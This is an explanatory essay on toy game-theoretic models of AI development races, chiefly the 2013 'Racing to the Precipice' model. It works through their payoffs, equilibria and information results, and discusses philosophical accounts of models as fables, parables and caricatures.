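# Stylized models of AI races as fables, caricatures and how-possibly explanations

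## What toy models of AI races are, and why their use is disputed

A toy model of an AI race is a small mathematical game. A few players, usually companies or states, compete to build a very powerful AI system first, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. The modeller writes down what each player wants and works out what they will all do. The modeller knows that much of this description is false, since real races do not have two identical competitors who choose once and never reconsider. Philosophers of science use the word "target" for the part of reality that a model is meant to help us understand, which here is competition among AI developers or governments.

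These games reach well beyond the people who solve them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented the first formal one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) still cites it for the point that competition could lead programmers to loosen restraints. On the legal site Just Security, Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, present mutual restraint as "the rational choice for each state". Other writers use very similar games to conclude that restraint is hopeless. Behind this dispute about AI policy is a more basic one about what, if anything, people can learn about policy from a game with false assumptions.

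### The common form

In most race models, the first player to finish wins a prize, such as commercial leadership or military supremacy. Going faster raises a player's chance of winning but also the chance of a disaster, such as humans losing control of the winning system. In the 2013 model, several teams differ in skill, and each chooses a level of precaution, which slows it down. The fastest team wins, and whether its AI works or causes a disaster depends on how careful that team was.

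Later versions change the players and their choices. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that can either pause or race, and set the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15 percent. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three laboratories that divide their computing power between research and serving customers.

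In nearly all of these games, players have an incentive to speed up because the winner keeps most of the prize, while a disaster harms everyone. A player that speeds up gets the full benefit of its better odds of winning, but the others bear part of the added danger. Economists call harm that falls on other people an externality, and Gan calls this one the hazard externality.

### Payoffs, equilibria and two famous games

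In game theory, a payoff is a number that represents how much a player values an outcome. When two players have two choices each, a table can show every outcome of the game. The table below uses the standard letters from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, with the choices relabelled for an AI race. The first letter in each cell is side A's payoff and the second is side B's.

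| | B pauses | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | R, R | S, T |
| A builds | T, S | P, P |

R is the reward for mutual restraint, P the punishment for mutual racing, T the "temptation" payoff for building while the other side pauses, and S the "sucker" payoff for pausing while the other side builds.

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. If B pauses, A does better by building, because T > R. If B builds, A still does better by building, because P > S. Building is therefore a dominant strategy, one that is better whatever the other side does. The same is true for B, so both build and get P, although both would have preferred R. Mutual building is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own.

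If R instead beats T, while R still beats P and P still beats S, the game becomes a stag hunt, a coordination game. The name comes from a passage in Rousseau about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Neither choice is dominant any more, because A wants to pause if B pauses and to build if B builds. The game has two equilibria, mutual pausing and mutual building, and both sides prefer the first. Each side's doubt that the other will pause keeps them from it, which is why some authors call the game a trust dilemma.

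*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, models a race between two sides that can each choose whether to build AI. If neither builds, nothing happens. If only one builds, it either wins the race or, with some probability, loses control of its AI, which is a disaster for everybody. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first, and the risk of losing control is the same. Losing the race is exactly as bad as winning it is good.

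Suppose winning is worth 10, losing −10, disaster −90 and mutual pausing (R) 0. With a 5 percent chance of losing control, T is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−90) = 5. Similar calculations give −4.5 for P and −14 for S. The order is T > R > P > S, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. If the chance rises to 20 percent, T drops to −10, P to −18 and S to −26, while R stays at 0. R is now the highest payoff, and the game is a stag hunt. The switch happens at 10 percent, a threshold that depends only on how bad disaster is relative to how good winning is. If disaster were 99 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold would be 1 percent.

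A comparative static is a result that shows how a model's equilibrium shifts when one number changes and the rest stay fixed. Race papers consist largely of these results. Armstrong and colleagues found, for example, that less enmity between the teams always lowers the risk of disaster in their game.

A stag hunt does not guarantee restraint, though. With the same payoffs and a 15 percent chance of losing control, mutual pausing is an equilibrium. But a side that has no idea what its rival will do, and so treats building and pausing as equally likely, expects −9.25 from building and −11 from pausing, so it builds. With these payoffs, pausing becomes the better choice for such a side only when the chance of losing control exceeds about 18 percent.

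It is also hard to tell from what people say which game they think they are in. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with an exchange from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he answered "I think so." If he meant that his company would stop once the others had stopped, then R exceeds T and the game is a stag hunt. If he meant only that a joint pause would be better than a joint race, then R exceeds P, which is also true in a prisoner's dilemma.

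### From patent races to AI races

The economics behind these games is older than the worry about AI. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), by Fudenberg and Koh, traces it to models of firms racing to develop a new technology. The early models, by Loury (1979), Lee and Wilde (1980), and Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), gave each firm a single investment decision and related market structure to the speed of research. Between 1983 and 1987, Fudenberg and his co-authors, and then Harris and Vickers, let firms watch their rivals and respond, so that a laggard could leapfrog the leader or give up. None of these models included a shared disaster. The 2013 AI paper did, but it came from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and none of the seven works in its reference list was on patent races. The two lines of research were not fully combined until 2026. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*,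 by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), added market structure and scarce resources to the 2013 idea. Fudenberg, four decades after his patent-race work, wrote two papers with Koh in which firms can see one another and slow down, and Gan added a numerical scenario.

### The puzzle

Each of these papers describes an imaginary situation, the model world, in which all of its assumptions hold exactly. The theorems are true there, and readers can check the algebra, but it is hard to justify applying them to the real world.

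Many of the assumptions are idealizations, meaning deliberately false statements, usually made to simplify. In *Models and Modelling in Economics*, a survey of the philosophical literature, Morgan and Knuuttila (2008) describe Nancy Cartwright's distinction between idealizing, which changes a feature of the thing being modelled, and abstracting, which leaves a feature out. Race models do both. A model that omits domestic politics is abstracting. The 2013 model idealizes by assuming that every team feels exactly the same enmity towards every other. So does the two-country game in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon 2025), a RAND Corporation paper for policymakers, by assuming that exactly one country is certain to develop the technology.

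A theorem states that a conclusion follows if certain assumptions hold. When they do not hold, the conclusion may still be true, or roughly true, but the proof no longer shows that it is.

Yet papers that use these models draw conclusions about the world. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between nations and merging research groups, and sum up one result as "Friendly teams make friendly AIs." Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues begin their abstract with firms in a model and end it with what "AGI risk depends" on. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes furthest, stating that the fear of preemption (a rival getting there first) "will dominate both parties' calculus". Gan is more careful, calling his numbers a scenario and putting "in the model" before his verdict on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety agreement that six AI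 and chip companies signed in September 2026. But he does apply the model to the accord, and readers can reasonably ask what they can learn about the accord from it.

The models can reach different conclusions because they describe different model worlds. Abraham and colleagues take their game to suggest that incentives will favour acceleration until countries find a way to coordinate. Roussel and colleagues find that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve each state's own interest, provided that losing control would be costly enough. They can both be right about their own games. Their disagreement is over which game resembles the rivalry between the United States and China, and neither side can settle that with a proof.

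The mathematics alone does not determine what a model is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a second example of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each have a cap in the colour the other wants and decide whether to hand it over. Their payoffs are ordered the same way as the prisoners'. Only a story makes one payoff table about caps and another about superintelligence. Morgan and Knuuttila report Morgan's view that such stories are part of the model's identity. If so, a critic has to examine the story as closely as the proof.

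In the modellers' defence, people who avoid formal models also rely on assumptions about payoffs, but don't write them down. The forum post quotes the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in 2024 that any arms-control equilibrium around superintelligence would be "extremely unstable" because the incentive to race ahead is too great. That amounts to claiming that T is larger than R, and the small table lets readers ask what would have to be true for that to hold. The table can be useful in this way even if it isn't an accurate picture of anything. Philosophers disagree about whether it can support anything beyond a sharper question.

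### Four things a reader might take from a model

Part of the dispute arises because people draw different conclusions from the same text. One example is the most surprising result in the 2013 paper, that the risk of disaster in its game is lowest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own.

Read as a theorem, this is a statement about the model world and needs only a correct derivation.

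A reader might instead take away a possible mechanism, in which a leading team that can see a rival close behind may cut precautions to stay ahead. To accept this, the reader needs not only the derivation but also some reason to believe that real developers could be in that position, with precautions that take time and a lead small enough to worry about. The reader does not yet need evidence that any laboratory has behaved this way. The sentence about programmers in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* makes this modest kind of claim, since its verb is "could".

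Explaining what is actually happening requires much more. Suppose a company shortens its safety testing a week after a competitor publishes strong results. To show that the results caused the change, we need evidence from outside the model that the people in charge knew about the results and acted on them, and that a budget cut or a routine schedule change doesn't explain the decision equally well.

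For a forecast, such as that publishing capability results over the next few years will raise the risk of disaster, all of this must also hold in the future. The mechanism must keep operating and must outweigh any opposing effects. For example, published results might also help outsiders spot a dangerous system, but the 2013 game doesn't include outsiders. A numerical forecast also needs measured inputs.

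A model with a long record of good predictions could earn trust in its forecasts before anyone understood why it worked. Economists often cite Milton Friedman's 1953 essay on method for the view that unrealistic assumptions do no harm as long as the predictions come out right. Race models have no record of good predictions, because the event they are about has not happened, and in the versions where it ends in extinction, nobody would survive to check the forecast.

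## Working out exactly what a race model proves

A reader has to know what follows from a race model's assumptions before asking what can be learned from it about real laboratories. Authors often summarise a result more broadly than they have proved it. The 2013 model is good to practise on because it is short enough to rework by hand, and because its authors state their most surprising result, about the danger of information, differently in the abstract and the body.

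### The rules of the game

Armstrong and colleagues imagine n teams racing to build AI. Each team's capability c is drawn at random from between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the other teams took.

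Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

The meaning of µ is less obvious. A team can gain at most one point of score by dropping its precautions, so µ measures how much capability matters compared with recklessness. At µ = 10, in 81 percent of races between two teams, their capabilities differ by more than one point, and the weaker team can't overtake a fully safe leader even by abandoning safety. When µ is close to 0, capability hardly matters and the most reckless team wins. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) reuse the model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* to study a pledge by developers to give away enormous profits.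 They interpret µ as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it safe.

Armstrong and colleagues solve for a Nash equilibrium in three versions of the game. In the first, teams know nothing about anyone's capability. In the second ("private information"), each team knows only its own capability, and in the third ("public information"), each knows every team's. They suggest that real teams might reach the equilibrium gradually, each reducing its safety a little in response to the others.

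### When no team knows any capability

A team might not know its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research when they wrote, because organisations knew what resources and knowledge they had but not how hard AI was or which route would lead to it.

All the teams are in the same position, so it is natural to look for a symmetric equilibrium, in which they all choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. To find it, suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

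The team's chance of winning goes up by ε/µ, however many rivals it has. Winning is worth s on average, because the AI works with probability s, while a rival's win is worth (1 − e)s. The difference is es, so the team gains ε × es/µ.

But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the probability that its AI causes a disaster is now higher by ε. This lowers the team's expected payoff by ε/n.

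In equilibrium the gain and the loss must balance, since otherwise the team would want to move. This balance is called a first-order condition:

es/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en).

If µ is at least en, the formula gives 1 or more, and the teams choose total safety. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en).

For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1.5, the formula gives s = 0.75 and a 25 percent risk of disaster. Each team expects a payoff of 0.375, although each would expect 0.5 if both chose total safety (s = 1). They don't, because a team that lowers s to 0.9 while its rival stays at 1 can expect about 0.508. The abstract describes each team as taking "the correct amount of safety precautions", but this is true only for a team that takes its rivals' choices as given.

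### When each team knows its own capability

A team that knows its own capability, x, can choose its level of safety accordingly. A strong team will probably win anyway, so it has more to lose by making its AI dangerous. A weak team wins only if all the others are weaker still, so it has more reason to gamble on less safety.

As before, we set gain equal to loss and cancel, which gives e(n − 1)s = x(1 − s′), where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The straight line s = x/k satisfies this equation if k = 1 + e(n − 1). A team with capability x therefore chooses safety x/k, or total safety if x is k or more.

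Under this rule a more capable team always has a higher score, so the most capable team wins. The average capability of the best of n teams is nµ/(n + 1). As long as µ is below k, average safety is that number divided by k, and the risk is

1 − nµ/((n + 1)k).

For larger µ, some winners are capable enough to choose total safety, and the risk becomes kⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ). In the example with two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1.5, k is 2, so neither team can be capable enough to choose total safety. The winner's capability averages 1, so its safety averages 0.5, and the risk is 50 percent, twice what it is when teams don't know their own capabilities.

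### When every team knows every capability

With public information, only the gap Δ between the two most capable teams matters. To win, the runner-up has to set its safety more than Δ below the leader's safety, s. Overtaking is then worth at most s − Δ to the runner-up, while losing is worth (1 − e)s, so the runner-up gains nothing by overtaking as long as s is no more than Δ/e. The leader picks the highest safety level that meets this condition, which is Δ/e, or 1 if the gap is at least e.

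If e = 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The runner-up could win only by choosing a safety level below 0.2, which would give it an expected payoff lower than the 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 it already expects from losing. If the lead shrank to 0.1, the leader would cut its safety level to 0.2.

The gap between the best two of n teams averages µ/(n + 1). If µ is no more than e, the risk is therefore

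1 − µ/(e(n + 1)).

For larger µ, the gap is sometimes bigger than e. Safety can't rise above 1 in those races, so Armstrong and colleagues add a correction of (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) to the formula. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1.5, the first formula gives 50 percent and the correction adds almost 2 percentage points, for a risk of about 52 percent.

### Does more knowledge mean more danger?

So far the risk has gone from 25 to 50 to 52 percent as the teams learned more. Other values of n, e and µ give a different picture:

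| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | µ | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 4.7% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 4.0% | 27% |

In every row, the teams are safest when they have no information, and the formulas show that this holds in general. When µ is small, average safety is µ/(en) with no information and µ/(e(n + 1)) with public information, and the first is always larger. No information is also safer than private information exactly when n + 1 is greater than e, which is always true because e is at most 1. Once µ reaches en, teams with no information take no risks at all, while some risk remains in the other two cases.

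Neither private nor public information is always safer. With two teams and both e and µ at 0.5, telling the teams each other's capabilities lowers the risk from 78 to 67 percent. A weak team that knows only its own capability cuts its precautions even when its rival is far behind. If it knew the rival's capability too, it would know that it could be careful and still stay ahead.

This exception is broader than one row of a table suggests. Under the formulas, if e is less than 1 and µ is no more than e, public information is safer than private information for any number of teams. With two teams, public information stays safer until µ reaches about 1.67 at e = 0.5 and about 1.44 at e = 0.9, so the teams don't have to be especially friendly. At e = 1, the two cases are equally risky up to µ = 1, and private information is safer above that.

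When µ is large, private information is much safer than public information. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 10, the risk is 1.3 percent with private information and 9.7 percent with public information. Armstrong and colleagues explain that with private information, a reckless winner has to be weak, so every team must be weak, which becomes very unlikely as µ grows. With public information, the winner takes risks whenever one rival is close behind, which is much more likely.

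### The abstract and the body

In their abstract, Armstrong and colleagues write that danger increases "the more teams know about each others' capabilities (and about their own)". Teams are indeed safest when they know nothing, for all parameter values the model allows. But the quoted sentence also implies that each further step in knowledge adds danger, which is false for many of those values.

The authors acknowledge in the body of the paper that public information can be safer than private when µ and e are low. But they drop this qualification in their conclusion, where they say that more information "increases the risk". They are more careful about the number of teams. They say in the abstract that extra teams "can" increase the danger, and in the conclusion that having fewer teams helps in "most situations".

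The abstract of the 2016 journal version, also by Armstrong and colleagues, ends with a new sentence that makes the practical lessons depend on whether the results "persist in more realistic models". This caution is sensible but concerns a different problem, because a reader could accept it and still believe that more knowledge always means more danger within this model.

Later writers have repeated both versions. Roussel and colleagues credit the 2013 paper with showing that knowing too much about a rival's progress makes a catastrophe more likely. In the model, learning about a rival means moving from private to public information, which sometimes makes a catastrophe less likely. *AI race*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the EA Forum, includes only the part that always holds, which is that moving from no information to either private or public information raises the risk. Bova and colleagues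 give the full ranking correctly, including the exception at low enmity.

The difference affects the advice people draw from the model. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share more when capability and enmity are both low, and to keep their knowledge secret when either is higher. Someone who had read only the abstract would recommend secrecy in every case. Secrecy also has drawbacks outside the model, and Armstrong and colleagues warn that it can get in the way of building trust.

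### More teams, less enmity

The effect of adding teams also depends on what the teams know. With public information, an extra team always raises the risk, because the runner-up is likely to be closer. With no information it raises the risk or leaves it at zero. (Armstrong and colleagues write that it "strictly" increases the danger in both cases, which overlooks the zeros in the table.)

With private information, extra teams can make the race safer. At e = 0.5 and µ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 4.7 to 4.0 percent. Armstrong and colleagues explain that only weak teams take risks, and that with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. This explanation is incomplete, because more competition also makes stronger teams willing to take risks. The winner takes some risk in 14 percent of races with two teams and in 24 percent with five. The overall risk still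 falls because the average risk these winners take drops from 33 to 17 percent.

The risk also doesn't keep falling as teams join. It is about 3.1 percent with three teams and almost the same with four, but 6.4 percent with six, which is higher than with two. A third team can also lower the risk slightly at low µ, where the authors write that more teams will "certainly" make things worse. With e = 0.1 and µ = 0.5, the risk falls from 69.7 to 68.8 percent.

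Less enmity never raises the risk, whatever the teams know, but how much it helps varies. For two teams with µ = 0.5, reducing enmity (e) from 1 to 0.25 lowers the risk from 75 percent to zero with no information, from 83 to 42 percent with public information, and only from 83 to 73 percent with private information. The slogan "Friendly teams make friendly AIs" gets the direction right, but with private information the risk for these two teams stays above 66 percent however close to zero enmity gets. The teams' scores are then bunched so tightly that a team adding to its precautions would mostly let weaker teams overtake it, and those teams take even fewer precautions.

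### Stating a result's scope

A reader can check any race model by starting with a list of its assumptions. Some are easy to miss because they are built into the notation. In the 2013 model, the single letter e stands for every team's enmity, so all enmities are equal, and the score c − s means that each unit of safety reduces speed by the same amount. The model also assumes that teams choose their safety once, that only the winner's precautions count, that the highest score wins for certain, and that the teams reach the symmetric equilibrium. Armstrong and colleagues mention several alternatives, such as giving teams fuzzy information about capabilities or letting the race unfold over time.

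The next job is to mark each result as true for all values of the parameters or only for some. Extreme values are a quick test: enmity at 1 and near 0, µ very small and very large, two teams and many. A single counterexample is enough to move a result from "all" to "some". No number of successful examples can move it back, because that takes algebra. For the 2013 model the marks look like this:

| Result | Values for which it holds |
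|---|---|
| No information is safer than private or public information | All |
| Private information is safer than public information | Some (it fails whenever µ is no more than e) |
| Raising µ never raises the risk | All |
| Reducing enmity never raises the risk | All |
| An extra team never lowers the risk, with no or public information | All |
| An extra team never lowers the risk, with private information | Some |

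A result that holds for all values of the parameters still depends on the model's other assumptions, and usually on some more than others. The economist Solow, in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956), called an assumption "crucial" if the conclusions are sensitive to it, and argued that crucial assumptions should be reasonably realistic. One way to find them is to change an assumption and redo the derivation.

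If each unit of safety lowered a team's score by only half a unit, cutting safety by ε would raise the team's chance of winning by half as much as before, and the no-information equilibrium would become s = 2µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1.5, both teams would choose total safety, and the risk would fall from 25 percent to zero. The danger in the model depends on the assumption that precautions slow a team down. Without that assumption, no team would have a reason to cut safety, whatever the enmity or the number of teams.

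Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, questioned that assumption in comments included in *Superintelligence 28*, part of an online reading guide to Bostrom's 2014 book. He suggested that if AI develops through long and frequent interaction with people, safety and capability might support each other. Customers might also reward careful companies. He thought the simple race model was probably too simple to fit reality well, and was mainly useful for probing assumptions and inspiring richer models. His objection doesn't affect the algebra, but it applies to every result in the table, because the danger they describe exists only if safety slows development.

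The comparison between private and public information also depends heavily on the rule that the highest score always wins. Under this rule, a runner-up can guarantee a win by cutting its safety just far enough, so the leader has to respond drastically to a close rival. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, call this a strong assumption. When they give luck a large enough role, public information becomes safer than private information even at high enmity.

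Once readers have identified the crucial assumptions, they can restate the result as a conditional. For the 2013 paper, the conditional might be that if precautions slow teams down, the highest score wins for certain, the teams choose their safety once and reach the symmetric equilibrium, and the other rules of the game hold, then disaster is least likely when no team knows any team's capability. Whether private or public information is more dangerous depends on n, e and µ.

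That is too long for an abstract, but a short version can still be correct. "In our model, risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability" is shorter than the sentence Armstrong and colleagues published, and it is true for every value of n, e and µ they considered, except in the trivial case of no enmity.

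## Reading the model as a fable or a caricature

In the 2013 model, risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability. This is a theorem about an imaginary race, so readers who want to apply it to real AI developers need some idea of how the two are related. Economists have argued about this kind of question for decades, because most of their models are just as unrealistic. The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein (2006) gave one of the most modest answers in *Dilemmas of an Economic Theorist*, where he argued that models are fables.

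### Models as fables

Rubinstein first gave the paper as his presidential address to the Econometric Society in 2004. He wrote that the word "model" sounds more scientific than "fable" or "fairy tale", but that he saw little difference between them. A storyteller invents a situation somewhere between fantasy and reality and leaves out distracting details, so that readers can notice something they would miss in real life. Anyone can dismiss a fable as unrealistic, but it is clear because it is simplified.

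On this view, models start from observations of the world but are not meant to be tested against it. An absurd conclusion shows where a model stops being useful, but is not necessarily a reason to reject it. The 2013 model has such conclusions. For example, when e = 1, µ = 0.01 and two teams know nothing about capabilities, both choose a safety level of 0.005, so they knowingly build an AI that has a 99.5 percent chance of causing a disaster. They do so because they can't quit and a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. Someone who reads the model as a fable can set this result aside and still use the rest of the model.

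Rubinstein's *Economic Fables* (2012) describes one of his own models, in which two people take turns proposing how to divide a pie. Each day of delay costs one of them the equivalent of 2 percent of the pie and the other 3 percent. In equilibrium they agree immediately. The one with the lower cost of delay gets the whole pie if he makes the first offer and 98 percent if he doesn't. Real haggling doesn't end like this, and Rubinstein claims only that the model may clarify the common intuition that people whose time is more expensive bargain from a weaker position.

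Rubinstein doesn't think the model made him a better bargainer either. When people asked him for help with buying an apartment or planning political negotiations, he told them his professional knowledge was of no use. He believes very few models in economic theory can support serious advice. Some of his colleagues hold that working with models at least sharpens their judgement. Rubinstein accepts that they are sincere, but suspects he would have learned just as much in a career outside universities. For him, economic theory studies "the logic of life", meaning the considerations people might weigh, and doesn't predict what they will do or recommend what they should do.

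This seems to conflict with another remark in the 2006 paper, that people return from a fable with "some sound advice or a relevant argument". The two are compatible if the advice is very general. People can take a warning about overconfidence from the story of the hare and the tortoise, but they can't use it to predict who will win a particular race.

Rubinstein also had some evidence that formal models can narrow people's thinking. He asked Israeli students to imagine managing a company in a recession and to decide how many of its 196 temporary workers to keep. Keeping 100 would bring the highest profit, but the company would still make a small profit if it kept everyone. When students saw the profits in a table, only 16 percent of those studying mathematics chose 100. Other students saw a formula that gave similar profits, and about 75 percent of them chose 100, with little difference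 between mathematicians, economists and business students. The formula may have looked like an exercise with a right answer, since many of those who chose 100 thought a real manager would lay off fewer people. But readers of a race model could make the same mistake of maximizing whatever is in the formula and forgetting other considerations.

A moral for the 2013 model might be that when taking care slows rivals down and the winner takes the prize, they may take less care than they would all like. Readers can then ask whether this is happening at a real laboratory, but they can't conclude from the fable that it is, that disaster is likely, or that governments should keep laboratories' progress secret.

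### Where the moral comes from

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright compared models to fables in *Fables and Models* (1991), but she later qualified the comparison. In *Models*, she points out that a fable usually comes with its moral attached, while a parable usually needs an interpretation from outside. In the Gospel of Matthew, for example, a vineyard owner pays the same wage to labourers who worked all day and to others who worked for an hour. People who heard only the story might take it for advice about pay. Cartwright thinks models are more like parables. What happens in a model is one instance of a more general lesson, but the model doesn't supply the right general terms for stating that lesson.

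Armstrong and colleagues attached the moral "Friendly teams make friendly AIs" to their 2013 paper, which makes it look like a fable, but their algebra supports other morals equally well. When no team knows any capability, the safety level is µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where e is enmity, n is the number of teams and µ is the importance of capability relative to recklessness. With four teams, e = 1 and µ = 1, it is 0.25. Halving the enmity raises it to 0.5, and so does halving the number of teams or doubling µ. A reader could therefore draw a moral about friendship, about mergers, or about making capability matter more than recklessness. The model doesn't include the cost or difficulty of any of these changes, so the reasons for choosing between them have to come from outside it.

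In *Economic Models*, the philosopher Gibbard and the economist Varian (1978) define a model as "a story with a specified structure". The structure is the mathematics, and the story gives the symbols their meaning. Two stories can share one structure, as the prisoners and the caps do, and then any theorem that holds in one holds in the other.

In the 2013 story, a losing team still gets 1 − e because it partly shares the winner's aims. Suppose instead that the teams care only about money, and that the winner of a successful race must pay each loser 40 percent of the amount it keeps. The payoffs are then in the same proportions as with an enmity (e) of 0.6, so the equilibrium is the same too. But the moral is now that rivals should share the prize, which they could do by contract without liking each other any better.

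Readers also have to decide how general to make the moral. "Teams with identical enmities may take too little care" is too narrow to be very useful, since no real teams have identical enmities, and "competition is dangerous" is too broad, since competition between bakeries, for example, doesn't endanger the world. The moral about care and speed is somewhere between these two. It might also apply to laboratories racing to publish research on dangerous viruses, but a reader would need to know some virology to say so.

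The line between fables and parables is less sharp than Cartwright's contrast suggests. The historian of economics Bruna Ingrao (2018), in *Models in Economics*, asks what readers should learn from the grasshopper that sang all summer and starved in winter. They might learn to save, or to be kinder to hungry neighbours, or perhaps just that singing is a joy. If even Aesop's readers choose their morals, Cartwright's question about where the interpretation comes from applies to fables too.

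The 2013 paper proposes a moral, and readers decide whether to accept it. They can use it if they have independent reasons for that interpretation, such as evidence that hostility between developers affects the precautions they take. They can't cite the theorem as a reason to prefer trust to mergers.

### Models as caricatures

Gibbard and Varian think a model should do more than supply a moral. They distinguish a model from an applied model, in which someone has specified which real things the story is about. The 2013 model is about "teams", so its assumptions are neither true nor false of the world until a reader decides that one team is OpenAI and another is Google DeepMind. Most of the assumptions are false once the model is applied this way, and Gibbard and Varian ask how such a model could still help anyone understand the situation.

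Gibbard and Varian set aside ideal models, which describe a perfect case that is interesting in itself or as a comparison. A race in which every team chooses total safety could be one. The difference between the teams' payoffs in that race and in equilibrium measures how much they lose through rivalry. The equilibrium belongs to a descriptive model, which is meant to capture how things are. Gibbard and Varian divide descriptive models into approximations and caricatures.

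Someone who uses a model as an approximation is betting that its assumptions are close enough to the truth to make its conclusions nearly true. Gibbard and Varian insist on this link between assumptions and conclusions, whereas Milton Friedman, as they read him, asked only for accurate conclusions. But economists often apply models to situations that nobody has observed yet, such as a race that could end in catastrophe, and then they can trust the conclusions only if they have some reason to trust the assumptions.

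The 2013 model is a poor approximation of a real AI race. The risks it calculates depend heavily on how much speed teams lose by being careful, and nobody knows how large that loss is for real developers. So readers have no grounds for treating its percentages as even rough estimates of real risk.

In a caricature, the modeller distorts reality on purpose to bring out one feature that a more accurate model might obscure. Gibbard and Varian's examples include Michael Spence's model of education, in which going to college does nothing for a worker's productivity. Spence didn't believe this. He assumed it to isolate another reason employers might pay graduates more: a degree is evidence of qualities the worker already had.

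The 2013 model exaggerates several things:

- **Winner takes all.** Only the winning AI can succeed or cause a disaster. In reality, several companies sell competing systems at the same time, and a company in third place could also cause harm.
- **A single safety dial.** One number stands for testing, security, monitoring and everything else a developer might do to be careful, and every turn of the dial costs the same amount of speed.
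- **A single decision.** Teams set the dial once and can't change it when they see how the race is going.

A caricature exaggerates features its subject really has. Russell Dancy made a similar point in a comment published alongside Gibbard and Varian's paper, where he wrote that critics of mainstream economics reject its models because they are "not selective but fictional". Brundage doubts whether safety slows AI development, and only evidence about real developers can settle the question. The dial exaggerates a real feature if some precautions delay releases, but if none do, it is an invention and the model isn't a caricature of AI development.

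### Redrawing the caricature

The details of a caricature aren't meant to be accurate, so its conclusion shouldn't depend on them. Gibbard and Varian suggest caricaturing the same complicated feature in very different ways and checking whether the conclusion stays the same, a test philosophers now discuss as robustness analysis. If the conclusion holds, that is some evidence that it reflects a real tendency and not the details of a particular caricature.

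The model lets teams choose any level of safety, but this assumption is easy to change. Suppose two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1.5 can choose only total safety or one particular shortcut. As before, neither team knows its own capability or the other's. The table shows a team's expected payoff for each combination of choices.

| Safety level with the shortcut | Neither team takes it | Only this team takes it | Both take it | Only the rival takes it |
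|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.508 | 0.450 | 0.436 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.389 | 0.250 | 0.222 |

The 0.389, for example, comes from a team that takes the drastic shortcut against a careful rival. The shortcut adds half a point to the team's score, enough to win seven races in nine, but its AI works only half the time.

With the mild shortcut, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, so both teams take it, and the risk of disaster is 10 percent. The drastic shortcut turns the game into a stag hunt, so the teams may end up with no risk at all or with a 50 percent risk. (The line between the two games is at a safety level of about 0.8.)

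With the original dial, both teams chose 0.75 in the only symmetric equilibrium, so a reader might have concluded that rivals like these *will* take less care than they would all like. With the switch and its drastic shortcut, both teams might be careful, so the two versions together support only the weaker moral that such rivals *may* take too little care. The switch also suggests that small shortcuts may be more tempting than large ones, which was hard to see with the dial.

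Redrawing one exaggeration doesn't prove much, and the others need to be tested in the same way. If the moral holds up, and if real precautions do slow development somewhat, readers of the caricature can conclude that competition pushes developers to take less care. This conclusion goes further than Rubinstein's fable because it is a claim about a force at work in the world. But readers can't tell from the caricature how strong the push is or whether something else, such as fear of lawsuits, outweighs it.

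### Models as cases and as criticism

In *Economic Models as Analogies*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2013) suggest that economists often reason from cases, without trying to establish general rules. Their example is George Akerlof's paper on used cars, in which the market can collapse because sellers know more than buyers about the quality of the cars. They treat this as a case that Akerlof observed by pure logic. An economist with a new problem can consider this case alongside experiments, historical examples and other models, and weight each one by its similarity to the problem.

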